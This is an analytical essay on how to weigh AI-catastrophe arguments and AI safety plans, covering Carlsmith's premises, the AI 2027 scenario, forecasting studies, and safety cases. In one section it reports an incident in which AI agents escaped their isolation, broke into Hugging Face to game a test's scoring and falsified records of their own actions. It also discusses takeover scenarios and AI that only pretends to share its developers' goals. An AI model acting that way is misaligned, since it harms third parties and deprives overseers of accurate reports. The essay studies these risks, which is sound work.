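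The inventor may object that scientists have often been wrong. Fantl considers a similar argument, which discounts new arguments because earlier ones of the same kind failed. He hopes that some restricted version can work, but worries that people could use it to dismiss almost anything, including most of present-day science. The argument is fair only when the earlier cases closely resemble the new one. Past attempts to build wheels with shifting weights are very similar to the inventor's case, but the fact that scientists have abandoned many theories is weak evidence against a law that has passed thousands of precise tests.

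Physicists can be very sure of themselves and still have open minds, though the inventor might also accuse them of being too confident for that. Katia Vavova (2023), in *Open-Mindedness, Rational Confidence, and Belief Change*, shows that a confident belief can be easier to overturn than a tentative one. Suppose someone examines a coin and is almost certain that it has heads on both sides. If it lands tails once, her confidence that the next toss will be heads should fall from nearly 100 per cent to about 50. Someone who thinks that a coin is slightly biased, with a 51 per cent chance of heads, should hardly change his opinion after a single tails.

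Vavova replies to a later paper in which Fantl argued that people need strongly held beliefs to resist fake news. She accepts that some confident beliefs are rightly hard to shift. If Donald Trump has his own hair, for example, he can ignore a convincing video of himself chasing a toupee. But she says he can do this because running his hands through his hair gives him better evidence than the video, not because he is confident.

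A physicist can therefore be almost certain that a wheel will fail and still say what would change her mind. A sealed machine that delivered 100 watts for a year, while instruments checked everything that entered or left it, would seriously challenge the law, though a display wheel that turned for months would not be enough. Her rejection also rests on four premises that others can test separately.

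The inventor can pass a similar test if he says beforehand how his wheel must perform and gives up the idea if the wheel stops. If he instead blames friction every time, he is protecting his belief from the one test he could easily carry out. But some disputes are about subjects with no tested law, no experts whose record an outsider can check, and no trial that either side could run. In these disputes, neither side can show that it has better grounds than a crank for saying that the other's argument must contain a mistake.

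## AI risk scenarios that seem convincing at every step

The debate over whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe is close to a dispute of this kind. Many readers find no step they would reject in an argument that it will, yet still doubt the conclusion. Two well-known arguments set out their steps clearly enough for critics to examine. Joseph Carlsmith's is a list of premises with a probability for each, while AI 2027 is a month-by-month story.

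### Six premises about power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. A system that makes plans can usually carry them out better with more money, computers and influence. If it has a goal its developers did not intend, it may try to gain power over people. Unlike a leaking reactor, such a system would work against the engineers trying to clean up.

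He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not everyone dies. Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true.

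| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
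| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | about 5% |

He gave two premises, the third and the fifth, a probability of only 40 per cent. On the third, he thought developers might only need a system that behaved well in the circumstances it actually met, rather than one that would never seek power under any circumstances, and he expected testing to reveal many failures beforehand. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that a world which had suffered that much might still get the problem under control.

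Carlsmith asks readers to treat these numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent.

### The AI 2027 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published AI 2027 in April 2025 with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Lifland ranked first on a long-running forecasting leaderboard. In their story, OpenBrain, a fictional American company racing a Chinese rival, trains AI systems to speed up its own AI research. This produces better systems sooner, and those speed up the research again. In the story's 2027, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, far exceeding human ability in every important field.

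The scenario has two endings. In one, OpenBrain presses ahead with a system that only appears to share its goals, and by 2030 AI has killed almost everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and people keep control.

In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team wanted the AI 2027 story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. A vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine. If a story contains 50 independent details and each has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is about 8 per cent. So a reader who finds every detail convincing should still expect at least one to be wrong. But a catastrophe would not require every detail to be right, so we can learn little about the danger from this calculation.

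### Six steps at 80 per cent each

Even a short argument loses a lot of probability along the way. Suppose it has six steps, and a reader gives each step an 80 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all six are true is

0.8⁶ = 0.26.

The reader thinks every step is likely, but should think it unlikely that all of them are true.

The statistician Nate Silver reasoned this way in August 2015 about Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages, gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance of passing each, and concluded that his chance of winning the nomination was about 2 per cent. By late March, Trump had passed four of the stages. On Silver's figures he then had a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but his chance in prediction markets was 75 per cent. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry that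 draws on Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses this case to explain how multiplying many stages can make almost anything look improbable, including things that later happen.

The multiplication itself is correct. For any three claims,

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*|*A*) × P(*C*|*A* and *B*).

People go wrong when they estimate the probability of a later step without assuming that the earlier steps have already happened. If they have, the world may be very different from the one the forecaster expected. For example, a Trump who had won the early contests was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind.

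Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that AI is very hard to control. If it is, each of the six steps has a 99 per cent chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 61 per cent chance. Any step considered by itself still has an 80 per cent chance, but the chance of all six is

0.5 × 0.99⁶ + 0.5 × 0.61⁶ = 0.50,

nearly twice the earlier figure. If the first five steps came true, the reader should give the sixth about 96 per cent.

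The product can also be too low because there is more than one way to reach the outcome. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a contested convention, so he never had to pass Silver's last stage. If two independent routes each have a 26 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 45 per cent. Carlsmith accepts this point and calls his product a lower bound. For example, systems that lack one of his three properties might still seek power, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

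A third problem is that people avoid extreme probabilities, so the answer depends on how many steps somebody chooses to list. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers similar ground to Carlsmith's premises but lists different claims, including that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. A reader who added that step at 80 per cent would cut the result by a fifth without learning anything about AI. Carlsmith checked for this by compressing his six premises into three, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent. He again got about 5 per cent, though he admits that he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

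The same reluctance can make a risk look too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how this happens when someone lists many ways an event could occur. Ten independent routes to disaster, each assigned a modest-sounding 10 per cent chance, give a 65 per cent chance that at least one occurs.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who reviewed Carlsmith's report, put the risk at more than 77 per cent. He argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If six things must go right and each has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of survival is 26 per cent and the chance of catastrophe is 74 per cent. People can therefore use the same arithmetic and reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about which outcome to divide into steps.

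Yudkowsky advises against the method altogether. Carlsmith takes the more reasonable view that some outcomes do require several things to happen, and that a forecaster who estimates the conclusion directly may be assuming the same steps without stating them. A sensible check is to estimate the probability both step by step and directly, and look into any large difference.

### Forecasters who stayed unconvinced

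From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, forecast risks to humanity and exchanged reasons. The tournament rewarded accuracy and reasons that helped others forecast better. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

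Other superforecasters assessed Carlsmith's premises one at a time for Good Judgment, a forecasting company. His employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, paid for the project. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares their answers with his. The superforecasters gave the first three premises 80, 90 and 58 per cent, all higher than his figures, but gave the last three only 25, 5 and 40 per cent. Proportionally, they disagreed with him most over whether damaging failures would grow into a permanent loss of human control, which he had put at 40 per cent and they put at 5.

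The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1 per cent, but their answers to the separate premises multiply to only 0.2 per cent. The multiple-stage fallacy may explain part of that gap. Another part may arise because each figure is a median, and the medians for the premises need not multiply to the median overall estimate. Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little, because the superforecasters' written reasons had not moved him much and he regarded the last premise as largely a question of ethics.

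A commenter on his post who had taken part in the 2022 tournament said that most superforecasters there had not engaged deeply with the arguments, and that "barely any arguing happened", at least in the commenter's own group. If so, the many good forecasters who doubted the conclusion may not have heard the best case for it.

The institute's next study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), dealt with this problem. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts for eight weeks in spring 2023. The participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

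The sceptics and the worried experts hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried experts' fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to policymakers and the public beginning to pay attention to AI risk, not to anything the sceptics had said.

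Both the sceptics and the worried experts expected AI to become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that it would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median worried expert gave 88 per cent. The groups disagreed about how often such systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the worried experts.

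Over the next thousand years, though, the sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI at 30 per cent, close to the worried group's 40 per cent. Some sceptics also considered their own low estimates for this century worryingly high. Rosenberg and colleagues chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so we cannot infer from the study how a typical listener would respond. But the results make it hard to blame the disagreement on a failure to understand the argument.

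Progress in AI in the several years since these forecasts does not by itself settle the dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues found that news of progress in many AI abilities seemed unlikely to change either group's estimates much.

Test scores are also open to interpretation. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses forecasters who expected higher scores for 2025 than AI systems achieved, and argues that this should not much change the views of forecasters as a whole. Someone who doubts that the tests measure progress towards human-level AI can expect scores to rise quickly and still think such AI is far off.

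### Looking for the flaw in AI 2027

A critic can also look for the specific flaws in an argument, as Donald Simanek does with inventors' wheels. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal did this for the calculation behind the scenario's dates, a program of about 300 lines that forecast when AI would outperform the best human programmers.

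The program extended a trend in AI's *time horizon*, the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In one version of the trend, each doubling of the time horizon took less time than the one before. titotal thought the scenario did not justify this assumption.

An example with invented figures shows why it matters. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The time for *n* doublings is then

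6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(1 − 0.9) = 60 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The total time for the doublings never reaches 60 months, however many there are, so the time horizon becomes infinite within five years. Ten doublings take 39 months and 20 take 53, so an AI that starts with a time horizon a thousand times shorter, and needs about ten extra doublings, reaches the same level only 14 months later. If every doubling took six months, the delay would be five years. On the accelerating curve, the forecast depends much more on the assumed shape than on what AI can do today.

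The flaw was easy to miss. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a blogger who had already experimented with the program recalls finding the accelerating curve suspicious and setting its probability to almost zero. The blogger still missed how strange the curve was, as well as several other problems that titotal found.

Lifland checked the critique for errors before it appeared and released an updated model that addressed some of the objections. titotal credited the team with being open to criticism, but said that most of the objections still applied. Lifland replied that the model was the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it had allowed people like titotal to find its faults. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of the critique, but argued that in several places titotal demanded too close a match with past data. In December 2025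 the AI Futures Project published a substantially revised model.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It estimates that progress on the measurable predictions ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
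|---|---|---|
| Best score on a standard coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The group also found that it had drawn its published graph of AI's time horizon incorrectly. The time horizon was growing at only two-thirds of the pace shown on the graph, but at almost exactly the pace of a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group put the rise from automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030 instead of in 2027.

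The group graded its own predictions, and it admits that some were easy. The grading also covers only the early part of the story, because the predictions about revenue and test scores came due in 2025 but the ones about losing control did not. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned (has the goals its developers intended) until something goes seriously wrong.

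titotal's diagnosis weakened the case for a date. It did not show that the events in the story could not happen a few years later, since a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. An inventor's wheel has almost nothing in its favour except his argument, but someone who gives up AI 2027's timeline model still has to consider Carlsmith's premises, which do not depend on it.

### A reference class in place of a law

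A physicist can reject a perpetual motion wheel because an established law rules it out. No established law guarantees that people will stay in control of the machines they build, or prevents a machine from planning better than a human. A sceptic about AI risk therefore has to rely on something weaker, usually a *reference class*, a group of past cases that seem similar to the new one. One candidate is the many failed predictions that the world was about to end.

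Carlsmith himself takes this kind of reasoning seriously. His argument strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also says that most of the people he discusses AI risk with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it, which may distort his judgement.

We can estimate how much a list of failures is worth. Under a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed, if *n* similar predictions have all failed, the chance that the next one comes true is

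1/(*n* + 2).

A hundred failed predictions of doom would give a probability of about 1 per cent, the same as the superforecasters' overall estimate for Carlsmith's argument. We would need more than 800 failures to reach the sceptics' 0.12 per cent from the list alone. Even then, the rule treats all the predictions as alike, but a preacher's date for the Last Judgement has little in common with an argument about computer systems.

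The estimate changes with the reference class. Humans have survived for about 3,000 centuries, so by the same rule the chance of extinction in the next one is about 0.03 per cent. The worried experts in the 2023 study preferred to look at what happened when a more intelligent species arrived. After humans reached most continents, many of the large mammals there died out, which suggests a far higher figure. That comparison has weaknesses too. As Carlsmith points out, chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice, and chimpanzees had no say in how humans developed, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

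Failed predictions of extinction are also flawed as evidence, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found the same problem in the argument that the particle collider was safe. People survive smaller disasters and can keep a fair record of predictions about them, and that record is more mixed. For example, experts who warned before 2020 that a pandemic was likely were right.

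People who worry about AI can also cite a track record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* claims that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the next five years in AI was nearly all correct apart from some dates. For instance, he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. However, Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, also co-wrote AI 2027, and one good forecast about AI's abilities is limited evidence about whether people will lose control of it.

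The sceptic about AI risk has to choose a reference class, and the estimate changes by a factor of 30 or more with the choice. No measurement has settled which choice is right. A physicist judging a new perpetual motion wheel doesn't have this problem, because energy conservation applies whether she compares it with Bhaskara's wheels or with James Cox's clock. Jeremy Fantl defends people who keep a belief against an argument they can't refute, but his defence is little help here because it applies to people who know the conclusion is false, which someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent doesn't claim to know.

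### A step that observation can settle

The sceptics in the 2023 study distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views. One step in Carlsmith's argument can be tested this way. He claims that a system pursuing a goal may seek access or resources that nobody meant it to have, because they would help it reach the goal. Reasoning alone cannot show whether AI systems actually do this.

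In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had given the agents a set of computer security problems and had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had received impossible problems by mistake, and they worked together to get a passing score anyway. They attacked the company mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, even though they recognised that this was outside their task. Some also falsified small parts of the records of their own actions.

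The incident shows that AI agents may break into other people's systems without being told to, and that large numbers of them can cooperate in doing so. One clear case was enough to establish this, but a month without any such incident would not have proved the opposite.

It does not show that the agents wanted power in general or had plans beyond the test. In a short summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to examine such questions after serious incidents. It also repeats OpenAI's early account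 that the agents broke in to steal solutions, a motive that the later investigation judged secondary.

The evidence also has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long records, though they describe those tools as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the cases they mark. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

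The incident is evidence that unintended power-seeking can be hard to prevent, which supports Carlsmith's third premise without proving it. His fourth premise requires systems in use to cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, and this was a test that caused no damage on that scale. Even if the third premise were certain and his other figures stayed the same, the product of his probabilities would rise only from 5 to 13 per cent.

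Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how a sceptic might respond to a demonstration. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent names an event with a 20 per cent chance. If it happens, their estimate rises to about 3.4 per cent, and if it doesn't, it falls to about 0.4 per cent. One of the most informative events their participants identified was a finding, by METR or a similar group, that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The July incident did not test those abilities, so a sceptic who had named that event could reasonably change their estimate by less.

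## AI safety proposals that seem convincing at every step

Sceptics about AI risk have no established law with which to reject a frightening scenario, and people who fear AI have the same difficulty with plans for making it safe. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published such a plan, "How might we safely pass the buck to AI?", in which developers hand safety research over to AI systems once they have built ones they can trust to do it at least as well as people. In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for a short explanation of how people who can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones can train an AI whose arguments they would be right to trust.

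As an example, Yudkowsky imagined that in 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had wanted an AI that would honestly say whether the organisation's forecasts of AI progress were badly wrong. Open Philanthropy could have trained the AI only on its own material and judgements. Whenever it ran an essay contest for criticism, its judges gave the prize to somebody who said that the danger was even smaller than they had thought. Training of this kind rewards an AI for answers that the judges like, and Yudkowsky could not see how it would produce better forecasts than the judges' own.

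He suspected that a long proposal that doesn't answer this question at the start is like a perpetual motion machine with too many parts. The inventor need not believe that any one part creates energy. He has added so many parts that he no longer keeps track of the conservation laws when he pictures the machine.

### A chain of small steps

Clymer replied with a deliberately simple scheme. Developers begin with an AI that faithfully imitates an expert doing three months of work. Several copies of it build and check an AI that imitates the same expert doing six months of work. That version builds one that can do twelve months of work, and so on for decades. Each version has to judge only a successor slightly more able than itself. Clymer argued that as long as each version is honest and can tell whether the next one is, people can trust the last version even though they could never check its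 work.

Twelve doublings turn three months into about 1,000 years. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of preserving trust, the whole chain has an 89 per cent chance. At 95 per cent per step, that falls to 54 per cent. Clymer accepted that errors might build up if nobody watched for them, but he expected the simulated experts to do so. They could, for example, work in a varied group whose members would make different mistakes. That would help only if their mistakes really did differ, and more capable models have so far tended to make more similar mistakes.

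One commenter objected that some work cannot be divided. Ten people with three months each can't always do what one person can do in six, because some problems need one long, unbroken line of thought and every handover loses information. He added that a system made of safe parts can still be unsafe. Alfred Kempe's proof about map colouring failed in a similar way, because each of his colour exchanges worked by itself but the first could spoil the second.

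Clymer answered that the chain was only an illustration. He expected people to train AI systems somewhat more capable than themselves, mostly on tasks with answers that can be checked, and then a little on tasks without such answers. The commenter asked why good work on the first kind of task should carry over to the second. Clymer thought it could if developers taught the AI to revise its views in light of evidence, as reasonable people do.

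By then the two sides nearly agreed on what the difficulty was. Clymer wrote that most of what people still have to solve is making sure the early systems do not just pretend to share their developers' aims. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could train an AI to imitate a person like him without making it dangerous, so he thought the plan failed at its first step. Engineers have built working nuclear reactors, so another commenter's comparison was kinder than Yudkowsky's. The commenter compared the plan to a description of a reactor that covers the cooling towers but leaves out how to control the reaction.

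Somebody else objected to the perpetual motion comparison itself. He estimated that the evidence for thermodynamics exceeds the evidence against any AI safety proposal by billions or trillions of bits. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, and 20 bits turn even odds into a million to one, so his figure is hard to take literally. But he was right that the gap is enormous. He also pointed out that neural networks are so hard to predict that people can prove very little about them, so proving that a plan must fail is as difficult as proving that it will work.

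Yudkowsky replied that he was asking how Clymer planned to get behaviour that people don't know how to verify, not claiming that any law forbids getting it. Without such a law, Yudkowsky cannot use a general principle to reject the plan. He can correctly say that a complicated plan is more likely to contain a mistake and harder to check, but this only justifies asking for the crucial step and does not show that the step is missing.

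These plans also contain nothing that must be conserved, as energy must be. People can often check an answer that they could not have found. For example, someone who can't factor 91 may still be able to confirm that 7 times 13 is 91. Yudkowsky accepts that developers can use this ability to train an AI to solve problems they can't solve. He and Clymer disagree about answers that nobody can check.

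### Asking where the work is done

An inventor who lists the height of a weight at every point of its circuit will find that the total climb equals the total fall. tsvibt, whose imaginary inventor kept redesigning a wheel to escape each objection, suggests five questions that could play a similar part for plans to make AI safe:

1. What work beyond human ability should the AI do, and which parts of it do the work, and when?
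2. How does it come to understand things that it did not understand before?
3. How does it organise its thoughts and actions so that they have large effects?
4. What decides the direction of those effects, and where did that come from?
5. Where do people have to make judgements, and how much depends on them?

To test a plan with these questions, we can ask the proposer to settle on one version of it and answer each question by pointing to a particular part of that version at a particular time. Here are answers to three of them for Clymer's chain and for the plan he described afterwards.

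| Question | Chain of simulated experts | Later description |
|---|---|---|
| Where does new understanding arise? | In the long simulated research, after people have stopped checking | Partly in training on checkable tasks, partly in later research |
| What fixes the system's aims? | Imitation of a real expert, passed on from version to version | Mainly the final training on tasks that people can't check |
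| Whose judgement does it rely on? | People's for the first version, then each version's judgement of the next | People's judgement of whether the AI seems safe and reasonable |

All three answers changed during the discussion. Clymer said openly that he was replacing an illustration with what he expected to happen, but the change matters to a critic because an objection to one version may not apply to the other. In the chain, people judge only a system that knows no more than the expert it imitates, and the plan then depends on the system's aims staying the same as its understanding grows. In the later description, people judge a system that is already somewhat more able than they are, so they must rely on how it appears to them when appearances are hardest to judge.

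tsvibt gives a more detailed warning about new understanding. If an AI gains it while at work, the proposer has to explain why its discoveries won't change what controls its actions. If the AI gains it in training, the proposer has to explain how training could supply an understanding of situations that nobody had yet met, unless the half-trained system was already a capable and possibly dangerous researcher. A proposer who moves between the two accounts can avoid both explanations.

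The third question applies to plans that combine many weak parts. The proposer may say that each part is too limited to do harm, while the whole can transform the world. This could be true, since a brain is made of neurons that can each do very little. But weak parts don't prove that the whole is safe, because somewhere the system must work out how to have large effects.

A good plan may also lack fixed answers. tsvibt compares it to a safe building in which different beams carry the load depending on where the furniture is. A critic who demands to know which beam holds up the roof might wrongly conclude that none does. An engineer can reply by calculating the load on each beam for every arrangement of furniture, but nobody can yet do the equivalent for an AI system. A reviewer of the post added that an analogy alone proves little and that any particular proposal may not have the fault.

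The test can show which step a plan depends on, but not whether that step fails. In the wheel, the heights add up to zero because gravity is a conservative force. Nobody has found a quantity for understanding, aims or judgement that must add up to zero in the same way.

### The claim that alignment is impossible

Some writers believe that a principle rules out safe AI. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2024 that an AI system keeps learning and rewriting itself, so a developer who promises that every new version will be as safe as the last is offering a "perpetual safety device". *Designing for perpetual control*, an essay that quotes him, argues that a machine that goes on changing for a very long time will sooner or later change in an unsafe way if only a tiny fraction of the ways it could change are safe.

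If every change carries the same risk, this follows. With a risk of one in 1,000 per change, the machine has a 37 per cent chance of remaining safe through 1,000 changes and almost none of remaining safe through 10,000. But the risk might fall as the machine, or the people who maintain it, get better at avoiding mistakes. Suppose that the successive risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The chance of never having an accident is then

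(1 − 1/2²)(1 − 1/3²)(1 − 1/4²)… = 1/2.

If the risks are 1/101² (about one in 10,000), then 1/102², and so on, the chance of staying safe forever is 100/101, or about 99 per cent. An endless series of chances to fail does not make failure certain, just as Zeno's endless series of stages does not stop a walker from crossing a room. A proof that control must fail has to show that no design can make the risk fall fast enough.

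According to the essay, a proof would have to start from premises that nobody has ever falsified, derive a requirement for control that no design can meet, and show that failing to meet it eventually leads to the end of humanity. Others would then have to check the logic and the premises. The essay does not carry out the derivation. One reader also replied that humanity as a whole keeps learning and changing indefinitely, so the same reasoning would apply to humans. Anyone who thinks human civilisation might last must therefore explain what makes the machine different.

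Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee AI safety, but a guarantee is more than most engineers offer. Proving him right in general would not show that every system will be unsafe. Similarly, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can tell for every computer program whether it will ever stop, but programmers can still write particular programs and prove that they stop.

*AI Alignment is the 21st Century's Version of Perpetual Motion*, published in slashframe, makes a different argument. The writer, a former philosophy teacher, thinks an aligned AI would have to function like a morally good person. On this view, good people act well because they have lived a human life, which a computer cannot do, so an aligned AI makes no more sense than a square circle.

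According to the post, Lord Kelvin discredited perpetual motion in 1850 by defining energy clearly, which let everybody see that the idea was incoherent. But a definition could not have settled the matter, because work and heat might not have balanced, and James Joule had to measure whether they did. The post also says that a flywheel would need infinite energy to spin forever, but without friction it would need none after the first push.

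The argument about AI has a similar weakness. Even if no computer can be a good person, developers might need only a system that does its work without harming anyone, as a good lock or autopilot does. In a footnote, the writer raises practical difficulties, such as knowing that an AI won't exploit loopholes in what its developers reward. These difficulties are reasons to expect trouble, and they apply much more to some training methods than to others.

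A physicist's rejection of a machine rests on four premises, and a rejection of all AI safety proposals would need similar ones. First, there must be a law supported by more than the failure of past plans. Second, the law must cover systems that nobody has built yet. Third, the critic must count everything that could keep the system safe, including people and other machines. Fourth, the plan must promise something the law forbids, such as perfect safety for all time. The developer may have promised only a low risk for five years. Neither Yampolskiy's comparison nor slashframe's supplies the first premise.

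### How a safety case deals with doubt about itself

No general law establishes that AI systems must be safe or that they must be unsafe, so developers have to argue for each system separately. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting.

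A safety case can be worse than useless if its writers already believe the conclusion. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that they had missed the key dangers. Almost everyone involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway", so they treated the safety case as paperwork. A physicist also knows that a perpetual motion wheel will fail before she looks at it, but she has a physical law to support her conclusion. Thirty years of flights were much weaker evidence, because a rare combination of faults could easily take longer than that to occur.

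Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, think that AI developers face the same temptation because they aim to show that their own system is safe. For instance, a developer might test for a dangerous ability with an unusually hard task and, when the AI fails, conclude that it lacks the ability. Barrett and colleagues recommend keeping a list of *defeaters*, specific doubts that would undermine a step in the argument if true. The developer's own team would look for defeaters first, followed by colleagues who did not work on the case, and then outsiders. They compare this to a trial, in which neither lawyer is impartial but each exposes the other's weak points. They also report that outside reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

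If the developers can neither confirm a defeater nor rule it out, the step it concerns counts as unsupported, and so does everything that depends on it. The developers then have to withhold the conclusion, whereas in Plato's dialogues a listener who can't refute an argument has to accept it. Withholding the conclusion is sensible when a mistake could do great harm, but the rule works only for doubts that somebody has thought of.

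A developer can deal with the rest by stating how confident he is in the argument. That confidence is separate from the risk that the argument describes. A weather forecaster, for example, may say that tomorrow will be sunny and that his forecasts of this kind are right 19 times out of 20. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate such a figure for part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that if an AI system made a new type of attack possible, the developer would detect it and take the system offline within seven days. The argument had seven components, all of which had to hold.

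They used two methods. One multiplies the probabilities of the components, and the other adds up the doubts about them, like the inequality that told G. E. Moore how much to doubt a sceptic's premises. To be 95 per cent confident in the claim, a developer who is equally sure of every component needs a probability *p* for each:

*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* = 0.9927

7(1 − *p*) = 0.05, so *p* = 0.9929.

Either way, he must be about 99.3 per cent sure of each component, or 99.9 per cent sure if there are 50. Barrett and colleagues used less demanding figures as an illustration, including 60, 80 and 90 per cent for the three pieces of evidence. Multiplying the figures left them about 20 per cent confident in the claim, while adding the doubts gave a lower limit of zero for that confidence.

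They doubt that anyone could be 99.3 per cent sure of claims about how attackers and companies will behave. The figures also need a source, and they tried asking 50 copies of a small language model to estimate how likely each defeater was to be right, then to reconsider after seeing a summary of the answers. The copies put seven of eight defeaters between 62 and 73 per cent, and repeated runs gave similar results. Repeated runs can show that the method is consistent, but copies of one model share blind spots. The method did better than the forecasting site Metaculus on a selected set of questions, but this is limited evidence that it can judge a safety case.

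The totals are low because every part of the argument has to be right. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might do better. As with a second inspector, the gain depends on how independent the arguments are. If two arguments each have a 90 per cent chance of being sound and fail independently, both will fail 1 per cent of the time. That figure rises to about 5 per cent if half of each one's chance of failing comes from a shared mistake, such as relying on the same faulty test.

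One of their examples also shows how a doubt can move from one part of a safety case to another. A developer can't test an AI for attacks that nobody has thought of, so he plans to watch for new ones after release. A critic doubts that the developer would notice a new attack soon enough. The method then requires the developer to assess the remaining risk, but he can't do this without knowing how much harm an unknown attack could cause. This brings back the problem of unknown attacks, which the monitoring was supposed to solve. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more effort into recovering from harm, which depends less on predicting the attack.

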